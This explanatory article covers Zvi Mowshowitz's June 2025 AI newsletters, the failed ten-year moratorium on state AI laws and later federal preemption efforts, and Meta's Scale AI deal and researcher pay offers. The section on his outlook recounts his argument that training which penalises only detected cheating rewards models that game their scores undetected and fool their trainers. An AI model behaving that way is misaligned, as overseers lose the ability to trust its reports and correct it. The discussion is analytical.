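# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of June 2025: the state-law moratorium, Meta's superintelligence hiring and the month's models

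## The newsletter and its posts of June 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long weekly digest of AI news, with his own commentary, on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. In June 2025 the digest covered a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years (the moratorium), Meta's expensive campaign to hire AI researchers, and new models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. He gave a verdict on almost everything he covered, usually within days of the event. The posts are a dated record of what one well-informed and worried observer believed in mid-2025, so readers can now check his judgments.

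Mowshowitz came to AI from games and gambling. *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, covers his time in Magic: The Gathering, a competitive card game, and his work in trading and professional sports betting. In *AI #120*, the weekly issue of 12 June, he called prediction markets on AI mostly a dud, because the questions people care about are hard to specify and few traders expect anyone to pay out after a technological upheaval. He still counts it as news about what people think if a forecasting site shifts its date for human-level AI from 2040 to 2030, though he trusts neither date.

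The posts appear on Substack, a newsletter platform, and again on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and the risks of AI. *AI #120* appeared on LessWrong as a link post that included the full text. Some people listen to the posts instead, and the narration of *AI #121 Part 2* (2025), half of one week's issue, runs for more than 75 minutes.

Both sites have comment threads, and the comments sometimes improve on the post. In AI #120, Mowshowitz wondered why Twitter could not block its more obvious spam accounts and offered to write the filter himself over a weekend if the company gave him access. A reader who had done this kind of work at large internet companies explained that spammers test their messages against the filter. A filter that catches 99.99% of the spam in a test set can still miss millions of messages once spammers find the remaining 0.01%, so much of the job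 is deploying new filters quickly.

### Inside a weekly issue

AI #120 follows the usual format, opening with a few short paragraphs on the week's main events, several of which only point to longer posts elsewhere. The table of contents then lists 36 headings, each with a one-line summary or joke. Eighteen of those headings reappear three weeks later in AI #123, so a regular reader soon learns where things are. The sections run roughly from what AI does today to what it might do later. "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment, "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" covers fakes, fraud and bots, and "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers policy. "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult", near the end, covers the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and is followed by a page of jokes.

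Two of the recurring headings, both near the top of the list, are for cases where language models offer "mundane utility" and cases where they don't. Mowshowitz uses the phrase for the ordinary, practical good that people get out of AI now, such as finding a bug, checking a diagnosis or summarising a badly written paper. He separates these benefits from the larger question of whether AI will transform or destroy the world.

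Under each heading, Mowshowitz quotes or summarises an item and then comments on it. A short entry in AI #120 concerns a paper in which AI assistance raised doctors' accuracy in diagnostic reasoning from 75% to 85%, while the AI alone scored 90%. Mowshowitz concludes that the doctors were already subtracting value at this step. He mentions a prediction by Aaron Levie, a technology executive, that refusing to use AI will one day count as malpractice, and a reply that malpractice depends on the profession's standards of care, regardless of what works best. He guesses that the change will take a while. In the entry's four sentences he does not describe the paper's cases or sample, so readers have to follow the link to judge whether the result would carry over to a clinic.

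One of the longer entries covers a tool written by an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for cancellation. Mowshowitz quotes at length from Brandon Roberts, one of the journalists who obtained the code. The tool looked at only the first 2,500 words or so of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had started on 17 March and written the tool the next day, and he told the journalists that he would never recommend acting on its output. If the report is accurate, Mowshowitz writes, the code was incompetent, and even good code would not excuse ending contracts without a second look.

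When a subject is too large for the weekly issue, Mowshowitz gives it its own post. He does this for nearly all new models, after waiting to collect other people's reactions. The weekly issue then only refers readers to that post and adds whatever has come in since. AI #120, for instance, has just a short section on a much-discussed Apple paper about the limits of reasoning models, because he had criticized the paper in detail earlier that week and needed to add only two later responses.

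### The posts of the month

The weekly issues came out on Thursdays, and one continued into a Friday. Two posts from early July belong with them because they complete the account of the moratorium.

- **5 June, *AI #119*, "Goodbye AISI?"** The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a body that tests AI models, as CAISI. Mowshowitz could not tell whether this was the end of the institute or a change of label to calm its critics.
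- **12 June, AI #120, "While o3 Turned Pro".** OpenAI released o3-pro, and opposition to the moratorium grew among Republicans.
- **19 June, AI #121 Part 1.** The main matter is everyday use, especially the new connections between chatbots and people's private data, and the openings these give to attackers.
- **20 June, AI #121 Part 2, "The OpenAI Files".** This half takes in a compilation of documents about OpenAI's conduct, several policy disputes, and reports of chatbots feeding their users' delusions.
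- **26 June, AI #122, "Paying The Market Price".** The title refers to what Meta was offering researchers.
- **1 July, a separate post on the moratorium.** It covers the Senate's decision to strip the provision from the budget bill.
- **3 July, AI #123, "Moratorium Moratorium".** Mowshowitz, in *AI #123*, looked back on the 99–1 vote and called the week otherwise fairly quiet.

Between weekly issues, Mowshowitz replied to "The Gentle Singularity", an essay by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and analyzed the RAISE Act, New York's bill on safety rules for the largest AI developers. He also responded to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience while in use, and covered a House hearing on AI that he found hopeful.

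### The outlook behind the verdicts

Mowshowitz can sound enthusiastic about AI in the opening pages of an issue. He wants AI tutors in schools and is pleased at how readily doctors have adopted the technology. But much further down in AI #120, he writes of "the very real danger that AI will soon kill everyone". He considers Anthropic less irresponsible than its rivals but says that it too has no credible technical plan for surviving superintelligence, by which he means AI far beyond human ability.

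Part of this fear comes from how developers train models. They reward outputs that score well on some measure, and under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Mowshowitz borrows a list of four ways this happens from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. The measure may contain error. Improving the measure may not advance the real goal, because the two were only correlated. The relation between measure and goal may break down at extreme values. Or an adversary may exploit the measure deliberately. He thinks training in 2025 mostly suffers from the first two problems, and that more capable systems will bring on the other two because they will be able to create extreme or adversarial situations themselves.

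A week earlier, in *AI #119*, he had applied similar reasoning to cheating. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it gaming its score, they reward undetected cheating along with honest work. The method works as long as people are better at catching cheating than the model is at hiding it. After that, training selects for models that fool their trainers. This is a good argument about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is, and justifying the word "soon" would require a separate forecast of how fast capabilities will grow.

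The economist Tyler Cowen had declared that OpenAI's o3 was artificial general intelligence, a term usually reserved for AI that matches people across most tasks. He still expected AI to add only half a percentage point to annual economic growth, and he worried mainly about misuse by governments. Mowshowitz was disappointed that Cowen had not changed these views.

On jobs, Mowshowitz is closer to the economists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In AI #119, Mowshowitz ruled this out for the first year but found the claim about entry-level jobs plausible within five. He thought 10% unemployment unlikely unless AI became truly transformative, because of what he calls "shadow jobs", work that people value but not quite enough to pay for at present.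 As AI frees up labour and prices adjust, some of that work becomes worth paying for. The economist Kevin Bryan went further. He was very confident that Amodei's scenario could not happen, arguing that people in AI misjudge how technical progress turns into actual use. Mowshowitz granted that the occupations under discussion made up only about 2% of employment and that translators were, statistically, still keeping their jobs. But he considered such figures a poor guide to what happens once AI does a job as well as a person, when he expects employment in that job to collapse quickly.

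Mowshowitz asked little of government in June 2025, given how much he fears from AI. He thought reasonable people could disagree about SB 1047, the California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, but that they could not reasonably oppose basic transparency rules, which would require every frontier company to disclose roughly what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already disclosed voluntarily. He also wanted CAISI to check American models for backdoors and security flaws after their release, though its announcement mentioned only "adversary" systems. He did not expect such rules to be sufficient. Writing that month about a California report on AI policy, he called transparency a deal to accept for now and complained that the report treated it as the only tool. The hope is that a government that can see what the companies are doing will be better able to choose stronger measures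 later. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz still wished that the government would define a framework for responsible AI development, and thought the current one was preventing it.

In most other fields he would like fewer rules. He welcomed an AI tool at the Food and Drug Administration because he thought slow drug review was killing people, although he disliked how little the agency disclosed about the tool. He argued that laws that look stupid when applied to AI are mostly stupid in general, and offered to support anyone who wanted to repeal them entirely. The main exception is chips, where he favours strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He spent much of the month attacking David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, for treating the "AI race" as a contest for market share, because he thinks the race that matters is the one to superintelligence.

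Later in the year, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he expected powerful AI to arrive modestly later than he had before. He had also raised his estimate of the risk because of American policy on chip exports and the alignment problems that reinforcement learning (training by reward) was causing.

### A dispute about what gets in

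Mowshowitz opened the first part of AI #121 by apologising for splitting the post. The week's material had passed his soft limit on length, and he promised to raise the bar for inclusion so that splitting would not become a habit. One LessWrong reader found this confusing because the bar already seemed very low. This reader mostly skipped the posts because so much of the supposed news was "random tweets" by people in or near the rationalist community around LessWrong. Another reader agreed and asked for more statistics and technical reports.

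A defender compared the digest to a stack of research papers, arguing that skimming many papers on one topic proves useful over the years, even if only one part in a hundred interests the reader. The alternative, the defender said, is to find the relevant tweets oneself.

The complaint about evidence is stronger than the one about the circle. The moratorium section of AI #120 relies heavily on tweets, but two Republican members of the House, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene, wrote some of the most important ones. A legislator's announcement of how she will vote is very good evidence, even in a tweet.

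The entry on Replit, a coding company, is shakier. It begins with the claim that AI had made Replit's engineers three to four times as productive and that the company had cut its staff from 130 to 70. Mowshowitz then quotes the chief executive, Amjad Masad, explaining that the layoff came a year earlier, when the company was failing, and that more people quit afterwards. Mowshowitz still concludes that Replit has far fewer engineers than it would have had without the jump in productivity. He may be right, but Masad says the company took off only when it launched its AI agent, and without the agent Replit might have had no engineers at all. A wider choice of sources would not always have prevented Mowshowitz's mistakes, either. AI #119 corrects the previous week's report that everyone in the United Arab Emirates would get an OpenAI subscription, an error that many news outlets had also made.

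Mowshowitz kept to the promised higher bar for a while. AI #122 and AI #123 each came out as a single post, and AI #123 had 31 headings, compared with 36 in AI #120. By AI #132 the digest was again split into two parts.

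## The fight over a ten-year ban on state AI laws

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as a short provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the centre of President Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any existing or future law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. When Congress overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption, it usually sets a federal rule on the same subject, but this bill contained none.

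The sponsors put the ban in a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule lets senators strike any provision of a reconciliation bill that has no real budgetary effect. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband money, so that a state wanting its share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Mowshowitz wrote that most people had expected the Byrd rule to kill the provision, and he suspected its backers of testing support for a later attempt, but the rewritten version survived the rule.

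Republican opposition grew through June, and on 29 June Cruz struck a deal with one opponent, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The deal cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on matters such as children's online safety, as long as they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Mowshowitz thought companies would use this test to sue even over the child-safety laws the deal was meant to protect. He saw only the shorter term as an improvement, because it made the ban more likely to expire before the most dangerous systems arrived.

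Blackburn backed out the next day. She said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states before passing its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Cruz told a reporter that the night was young, but he lost his support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

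### The patchwork argument and the thousand bills

The best argument for the ban is that a demanding law in one large state can become the rule everywhere, including in states whose voters never chose it, because a developer trains a model once and offers it across the country. A reader made this point in a comment on Mowshowitz's post about the vote. The White House later made a similar argument, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

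Complying with different state laws also costs money, which burdens small companies most. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, later gave the example of California's AB 2013. It requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, so a startup or an open-source project has the same duty as the largest laboratory.

Supporters also wanted to give Congress time to write one national standard before dozens of states built their own systems. Anthropic opposed the moratorium but shared some of this urgency. Its co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee in June that there was little time to create a sensible federal framework before an accident or misuse led to a hasty and probably bad one.

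Supporters of the moratorium cited more than 1,000 state AI bills as evidence that a patchwork of state laws was coming. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,054 for the 2025 session in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, looked into what the bills would do, and Mowshowitz reported his findings in AI #123.

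Adler's percentages reduce 1,000 bills to perhaps 12 laws that place specific requirements on AI developers. About 40% of the bills were not really about AI, which leaves 600. About 90% of those placed no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves 60, and states fail to enact roughly 80% of proposed bills. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so proposals in a given year mattered for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. If 80% of those also fail, eight become law, which is the figure Mowshowitz used.

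Mowshowitz granted that eight laws a year could add up, and that even one could be important. The count covers only duties on developers, while many state bills of 2025 dealt with algorithmic discrimination and, as MultiState noted, placed requirements on any organisation using AI tools. A bank operating in twenty states could face a patchwork of laws that hardly affected OpenAI. Adler's figures are good evidence against the claim that states were about to smother frontier development, but they don't measure the burden on businesses that use AI.

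The journalist Shakeel Hashim reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Mowshowitz understood to be essentially Meta, had spent seven figures on the campaign for the moratorium.

Mowshowitz answered the patchwork argument by saying that Congress could wait until a state passed a foolish law and then override it. The moratorium itself showed that this was possible, since it would have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had. Congress could also preempt one type of rule at a time, whenever it had a federal replacement ready. He saw no need for a blanket ban without federal rules to replace the state laws.

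The weak point in this argument is that Congress is slow. An ordinary preemption bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and companies would have to obey a bad state law while senators argued. Congress enacted neither a ban nor a national standard in the seventeen months after the vote, so quick relief was never likely. But this record is a stronger argument against the moratorium, because its supporters were asking states to stand aside for a federal standard, and the states would still be waiting for it.

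### Amodei, the populists and the parents

Dario Amodei made the industry's most prominent case against the ban in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in AI #120. Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and wrote that in ten years "all bets are off". No federal law made companies disclose what their models could do or take meaningful steps to reduce the risks. He asked the White House and Congress to set a transparency standard instead of a moratorium.

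Mowshowitz found Amodei's op-ed extremely helpful under the circumstances, but far too mild. Amodei thinks AI may threaten humanity's existence, which a reader of the op-ed would not have guessed. He also asked only for what Anthropic was already doing. The top comment on the *Times* site accused him of requesting regulation only to look responsible, knowing that none would come. Adler suggested passing the regulations to call the bluff.

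Republican populists had more power over the result. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium in it. Her manufacturing district in Georgia had 2.8% unemployment, and she feared that AI would take many of its jobs while the state could do nothing. Thomas Massie thought the bill would take away the leverage that had recently helped officials in his Kentucky district settle a dispute over building data centres near homes. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objected to unregulated technology built by people who did not share his audience's religious values. By 12 June four Republican senators opposed the moratorium: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Rick Scott.

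Mowshowitz traced the split to the 2024 election, when Trump's populist supporters allied with Elon Musk and other technology investors. The investors got control of most of the party's AI policy. After Trump and Musk fell out, the populists had less reason to defer to the investors and turned out to be as instinctively suspicious of AI as most Americans.

Child-safety and copyright groups had the most concrete complaint, because they stood to lose laws that already existed. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Congress was offering nothing to replace it.

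Almost no one in the public debate raised the dangers that worry Mowshowitz most. The podcaster Joe Rogan was an exception, saying that in ten years "we have a God". Mowshowitz was glad the ban was defeated but called the debate terrible because neither side had offered a plan for governing advanced AI.

Mowshowitz still held that anyone trying to pass a good bill should state the reasons that really matter. He argued that opposing a bad bill is different, because any sound objection will do and a few defectors may be enough to defeat it. A LessWrong reader disagreed and thought that, since safety advocates had just won on other people's issues, the natural lesson was to load a bill with things that others care about, or to make expedient arguments for it.

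The reader is right that the moratorium doesn't support Mowshowitz's rule. At most, he showed that the two were compatible. The frontier AI laws that states passed later are better evidence, because their sponsors openly wrote them to address catastrophic risk and still won majorities. But they won them only after bargaining away much of what the industry disliked.

### What the 99–1 vote meant

Mowshowitz first read the lopsided vote as a preference cascade, a sudden shift in which people drop a position once they see others dropping it. He thought nobody, including Cruz, wanted to be on record for the ban once it was sure to fail. Neil Chilson, a technology lawyer who favours light regulation, replied that Blackburn's reversal had thrown the Republicans into chaos just before the final vote on the whole bill. Their leaders, he said, therefore planned a 100–0 vote to reunite the party and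 signal that the tally did not reflect senators' actual positions. Tillis voted the other way, making it 99–1. Chilson thought the real fight had been very close.

The arithmetic supports him on that point. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if all 47 Democrats voted to strike the ban, four Republicans would have to join them, because an amendment fails on a 50–50 tie. On the night of Blackburn's withdrawal, a reporter counted three Republicans likely to oppose the ban, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis said there were more.

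Mowshowitz accepted most of this and edited his post. By AI #123 he agreed with the AI-policy commentator Daniel Eth on a combined account, in which support fell away quickly once opponents passed 50 votes, and the leaders then pushed the total towards 100 to hide where senators stood. The correction matters for any forecast because a proposal that fell a vote or two short was likely to return, while one with only one supporter in the Senate would have had no real chance of returning. Mowshowitz had warned on the day of the vote that its backers might try again.

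### What California and New York did instead

The states were meanwhile moving towards transparency rules. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The report came out in June 2025 and supported transparency requirements, the reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Mowshowitz had expected little from this group. After reading only part of the report, he judged it about as good as one could reasonably have hoped for. He complained that it went no further than transparency, but called on everyone involved to back the ideas in practice. California did so that September, when Newsom signed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI.

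New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a few days before the California report appeared, by 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB* (short for "read the bill", with an expletive). The act covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive smaller models derived from them. Developers had to publish a safety protocol and follow it, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. Only the attorney general could sue, for at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

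An industry group, the Chamber of Progress, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz answered that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything, because of the $100 million threshold. He also rejected the complaint that a 72-hour deadline would distract companies in an emergency, since the bill required only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short plain description. He wrote a two-sentence example. He thought the bill went very far to spare companies expense, and he strongly supported it but considered it insufficient. A reader added that legislators had cut its whistleblower protections between the drafts of 3 and 9 June.

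He also printed two forecasts. OpenAI's o3-pro gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law as written and a 15% chance of becoming law with negotiated amendments, while the prediction market Manifold put its overall chance at 57%. The bill became law with amendments, the outcome o3-pro had considered less likely. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which cited two people who had seen her edits. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it substantially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

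Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, compared the two states' laws. New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its higher fines and its broader incident reporting. Both states now apply their strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above 10^26 operations. These companies must publish their approach to testing and security, follow it, and report severe incidents. The rules also cover models that the companies use only internally. New York added an office that can write further transparency rules.

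This was close to the minimum that Mowshowitz had asked for. It also undercut the predictions of a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models, because New York copied much of California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither law explains how officials should analyse the incident reports they receive. Mowshowitz hoped that transparency would prepare the way for stronger measures, but that depends on officials being able to interpret what companies send them.

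### The ban's return

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement. That effort failed too. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. Cruz had similarly tried to use broadband funds to pressure states in June. An early draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not mention it.

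An order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection to every federal move since. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. Butler's group replied that the commission had no such power. Colorado had by then replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The state thus corrected its own law without help from Congress, though under legal pressure from the federal government.

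Proposals to Congress have meanwhile moved closer to the positions of the 2025 critics. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but would have let states keep their child-protection laws and their zoning authority over AI infrastructure, which had been Blackburn's and Massie's concerns. Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte followed in June with a draft that would, for three years, preempt state laws on developing models but not those on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

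The draft still had opponents on both sides. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it until the sponsors narrowed the preemption and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

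The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act, came much closer to what Mowshowitz had said preemption should look like. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly independent audits for large developers and a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating such an order. In exchange, states could not impose new obligations on developers in the areas the act covers: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a newer Illinois law. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte still presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but this time a federal rule would replace them.

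In AI #123 Mowshowitz told the industry that if it refused the debate on offer in 2025, it would like the 2026 debate less. His prediction has held up well for the bills legislators have proposed. The RAISE Act, which he defended in June 2025, gave no official the power to order a model's suspension on a finding of imminent danger, but the leading federal bill a year later included that power. Whether his prediction will hold for enacted law remains open. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

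The midterm elections have since changed the bargaining, because Democrats will control the House. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would leave the patchwork argument largely unanswered, since a strict state could still set the effective national rule. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must also get past a president who wants light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest law.

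As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. SB 53 has been in force since January, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

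## Meta's Scale AI deal and its offers to researchers

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI for a reported $14.3 billion to $14.8 billion. According to Evans (2025), in the newsletter issue *15 June 2025*, Scale managed about 100,000 contractors who created and labelled training data for most of the large AI developers. Scale's chief executive, 28-year-old Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new superintelligence lab.

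The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quoted in AI #120, called the deal "a very expensive acquihire", which means buying a company for its staff. A minority stake can serve this purpose because founders and investors hold much of their wealth in the company's shares. Once Meta had paid for nearly half of Scale, Wang could leave without giving up his fortune, and the investors had less reason to keep him. Thompson added that some of the money would pay for data work Meta was going to order from Scale anyway. Wang was an executive who had never been a researcher, but Thompson thought Meta needed leadership as well as talent.

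Buyers sometimes stop at 49% and take non-voting shares, as Meta did, hoping that regulators will not treat the deal as a takeover. Mowshowitz wrote that Meta was only "attempting" the purchase, because a 49% stake does not escape merger scrutiny. He was right about the law, since the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if it may substantially lessen competition. But no regulator stopped the deal, and a week later Evans (2025), in *22 June 2025*, wrote of the payment in the past tense. Evans expected most of Scale's clients to leave, since they competed with Meta and were reluctant to show their data orders to a company Meta half owned.

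### What the pay figures refer to

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was meanwhile recruiting researchers in person. Most of the sums quoted that summer were offers, and several of the figures came from people with an interest in the outcome.

- **$10 million or more a year.** Deedy Das, an investor whose firm backs Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that Zuckerberg was negotiating such pay with staff at the big labs in "cold hard liquid money". He had also heard of about three people in one week who turned down more than $2 million a year from Meta for OpenAI or Anthropic.
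- **$75 million.** A pseudonymous Twitter account passed on a story about an offer of this size to one researcher, along with reports of nine-figure offers to dozens of people at labs such as OpenAI and Google.
- **$100 million signing bonuses.** Sam Altman said Meta was offering these to OpenAI employees, with yearly pay as high or higher on top. He was well placed to know, but he was also trying to keep those employees.
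- **$125 million over four years.** This was Meta's first offer, in stock and cash, to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a start-up. Meta revised it after negotiations, according to *A.I. Researchers Command NBA-Style Pay Packages in Competitive Job Market*.
- **Up to $300 million over four years.** Wired reported that Meta had hired people on such terms, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said such statements were false.

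The last figure, $300 million, is particularly uncertain. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, described it as an offer that everyone had so far refused, and said the people leaving OpenAI had reportedly accepted smaller ones. Lucas Beyer, one of those who left, publicly denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus.

Typical offers to elite researchers were in the tens of millions, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025), which cited the *New York Times*. Most of that was stock that Meta would pay out over several years, so its value depended on the share price. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* recounts that some offers also included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers. Das's phrase about liquid money is still partly fair, because Meta's shares trade publicly and employees can sell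 them on receiving them, while OpenAI's staff held equity in a private company.

### Why Mowshowitz thought the offers were a bad sign

Mowshowitz called Meta's need to bid so high "a very clear negative indicator". A company with interesting work and a good reputation can hire for less, so a very large offer suggests that people see something wrong with the job. He added that everyone has a price, but paying it only in money is a poor way to get the best people or make them care about the work afterwards.

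Altman made a similar argument, and Mowshowitz agreed. They expected adverse selection, in which an offer's terms attract the people the buyer least wants. Researchers who care most about what they build will often refuse to leave a project they believe in, so an offer based on money should draw disproportionately from those who care least. A team hired this way may also develop a bad culture, because its members came for the pay and may leave once they have it.

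In *AI #122*, Mowshowitz added to the case by quoting the journalist Kevin Roose, who gave three reasons why money would fail to attract top researchers. They were already rich, expected superintelligence within about one to four years, and did not want to spend those years "building AI companions for Instagram". Mowshowitz also thought $100 million was surprisingly low for someone at the very top. Such a person could found a start-up, as Mira Murati had done after leaving OpenAI, and soon be running a company worth billions. Selling out later would bring a ten-figure bonus.

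He cited the Scale deal as evidence for this price. He reasoned that most of the money must have paid for people, because the deal had driven away much of Scale's business. The comparison is loose, since Meta also got nearly half of the company and some data work for its $14.8 billion, and the payment went to all of Scale's shareholders. A founder also runs a risk of failure that an employee with a signed contract does not.

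There was better evidence that researchers disliked Meta in particular. One told Fortune (2025) that people did not trust the company, which had laid off about 3,600 employees, roughly 5% of its workforce, earlier that year. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind lost far fewer people to Meta than OpenAI did. People in the industry told its reporter that experienced researchers could get a good salary almost anywhere and wanted an employer who shared their values.

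Adverse selection hurts an employer only if the people who respond to money also do worse work. Another of Fortune's sources thought many more researchers were mercenary than would admit it, though some were already too rich to be bought. If so, Meta's recruits may have differed little from the colleagues they left behind. Mowshowitz offered no evidence on this point, and a recruit drawn by high pay may also want more computing power or a bigger role.

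### The case for paying, and the eight from OpenAI

Researchers' pay was small beside Meta's other costs. The company planned to spend $65 billion on data centres in 2025, mostly for AI. Fifty researchers at $75 million a year each, the disputed top figure, would have cost $3.75 billion, or about 6% of that sum. At $20 million each, they would have cost 1.5%. A team that used the hardware slightly better could earn back its pay. Evans also pointed out that the Scale stake cost less than 1% of Meta's market value, while WhatsApp had cost about 10% of it in 2014.

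Meta had also fallen behind despite heavy spending, as the chip analyst Dylan Patel noted in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He asked what the company should have done instead. It could not quickly gain Anthropic's reputation, but it could pay more than anyone else. Mowshowitz conceded in AI #122 that Meta needed only a few people to say yes.

Meta's offers raised its rivals' costs even when researchers refused them. On 20 June, Mowshowitz wrote that he had little doubt the offers were raising OpenAI's expenses. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in an interview the same day that OpenAI was matching some of them, according to Barron's' *AI Developers for $100 Million?*. By July, OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay and $1.5 billion on cash pay that year, according to Evans (2025) in *13 July 2025*. OpenAI was growing quickly, so Meta's offers can explain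 only part of that spending.

In AI #122, on 26 June, Mowshowitz still judged that Meta's attempt "mostly isn't working". Meta had tried to hire OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and buy his start-up, Safe Superintelligence. It was instead recruiting Daniel Gross, who co-founded the start-up with him, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. It had also hired Beyer and two colleagues, who made up OpenAI's whole Zurich office.

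A week later Meta had hired eight researchers from OpenAI, and Mowshowitz wrote that they appeared to be "a big deal". He credited Jiahui Yu with leading work on three OpenAI models, including o3, and Hongyu Ren with creating the smaller o3-mini. He concluded that they must have received nine figures each, though he had no contract as evidence.

Altman told his staff that Meta had got "a few great people for sure" but had missed its first choices and gone far down its list. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he wrote. Yu's record makes it hard to believe Meta had to settle for minor figures. OpenAI was also reconsidering salaries across the board, which suggests Altman did not expect a sense of mission to be enough.

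Mowshowitz had changed his mind about whom Meta could hire. He still thought the campaign might be a bad move for Meta, but now believed it would disrupt OpenAI either way. He saw OpenAI's advantages as having equity with more room to grow and not being Meta.

### Superintelligence or market share

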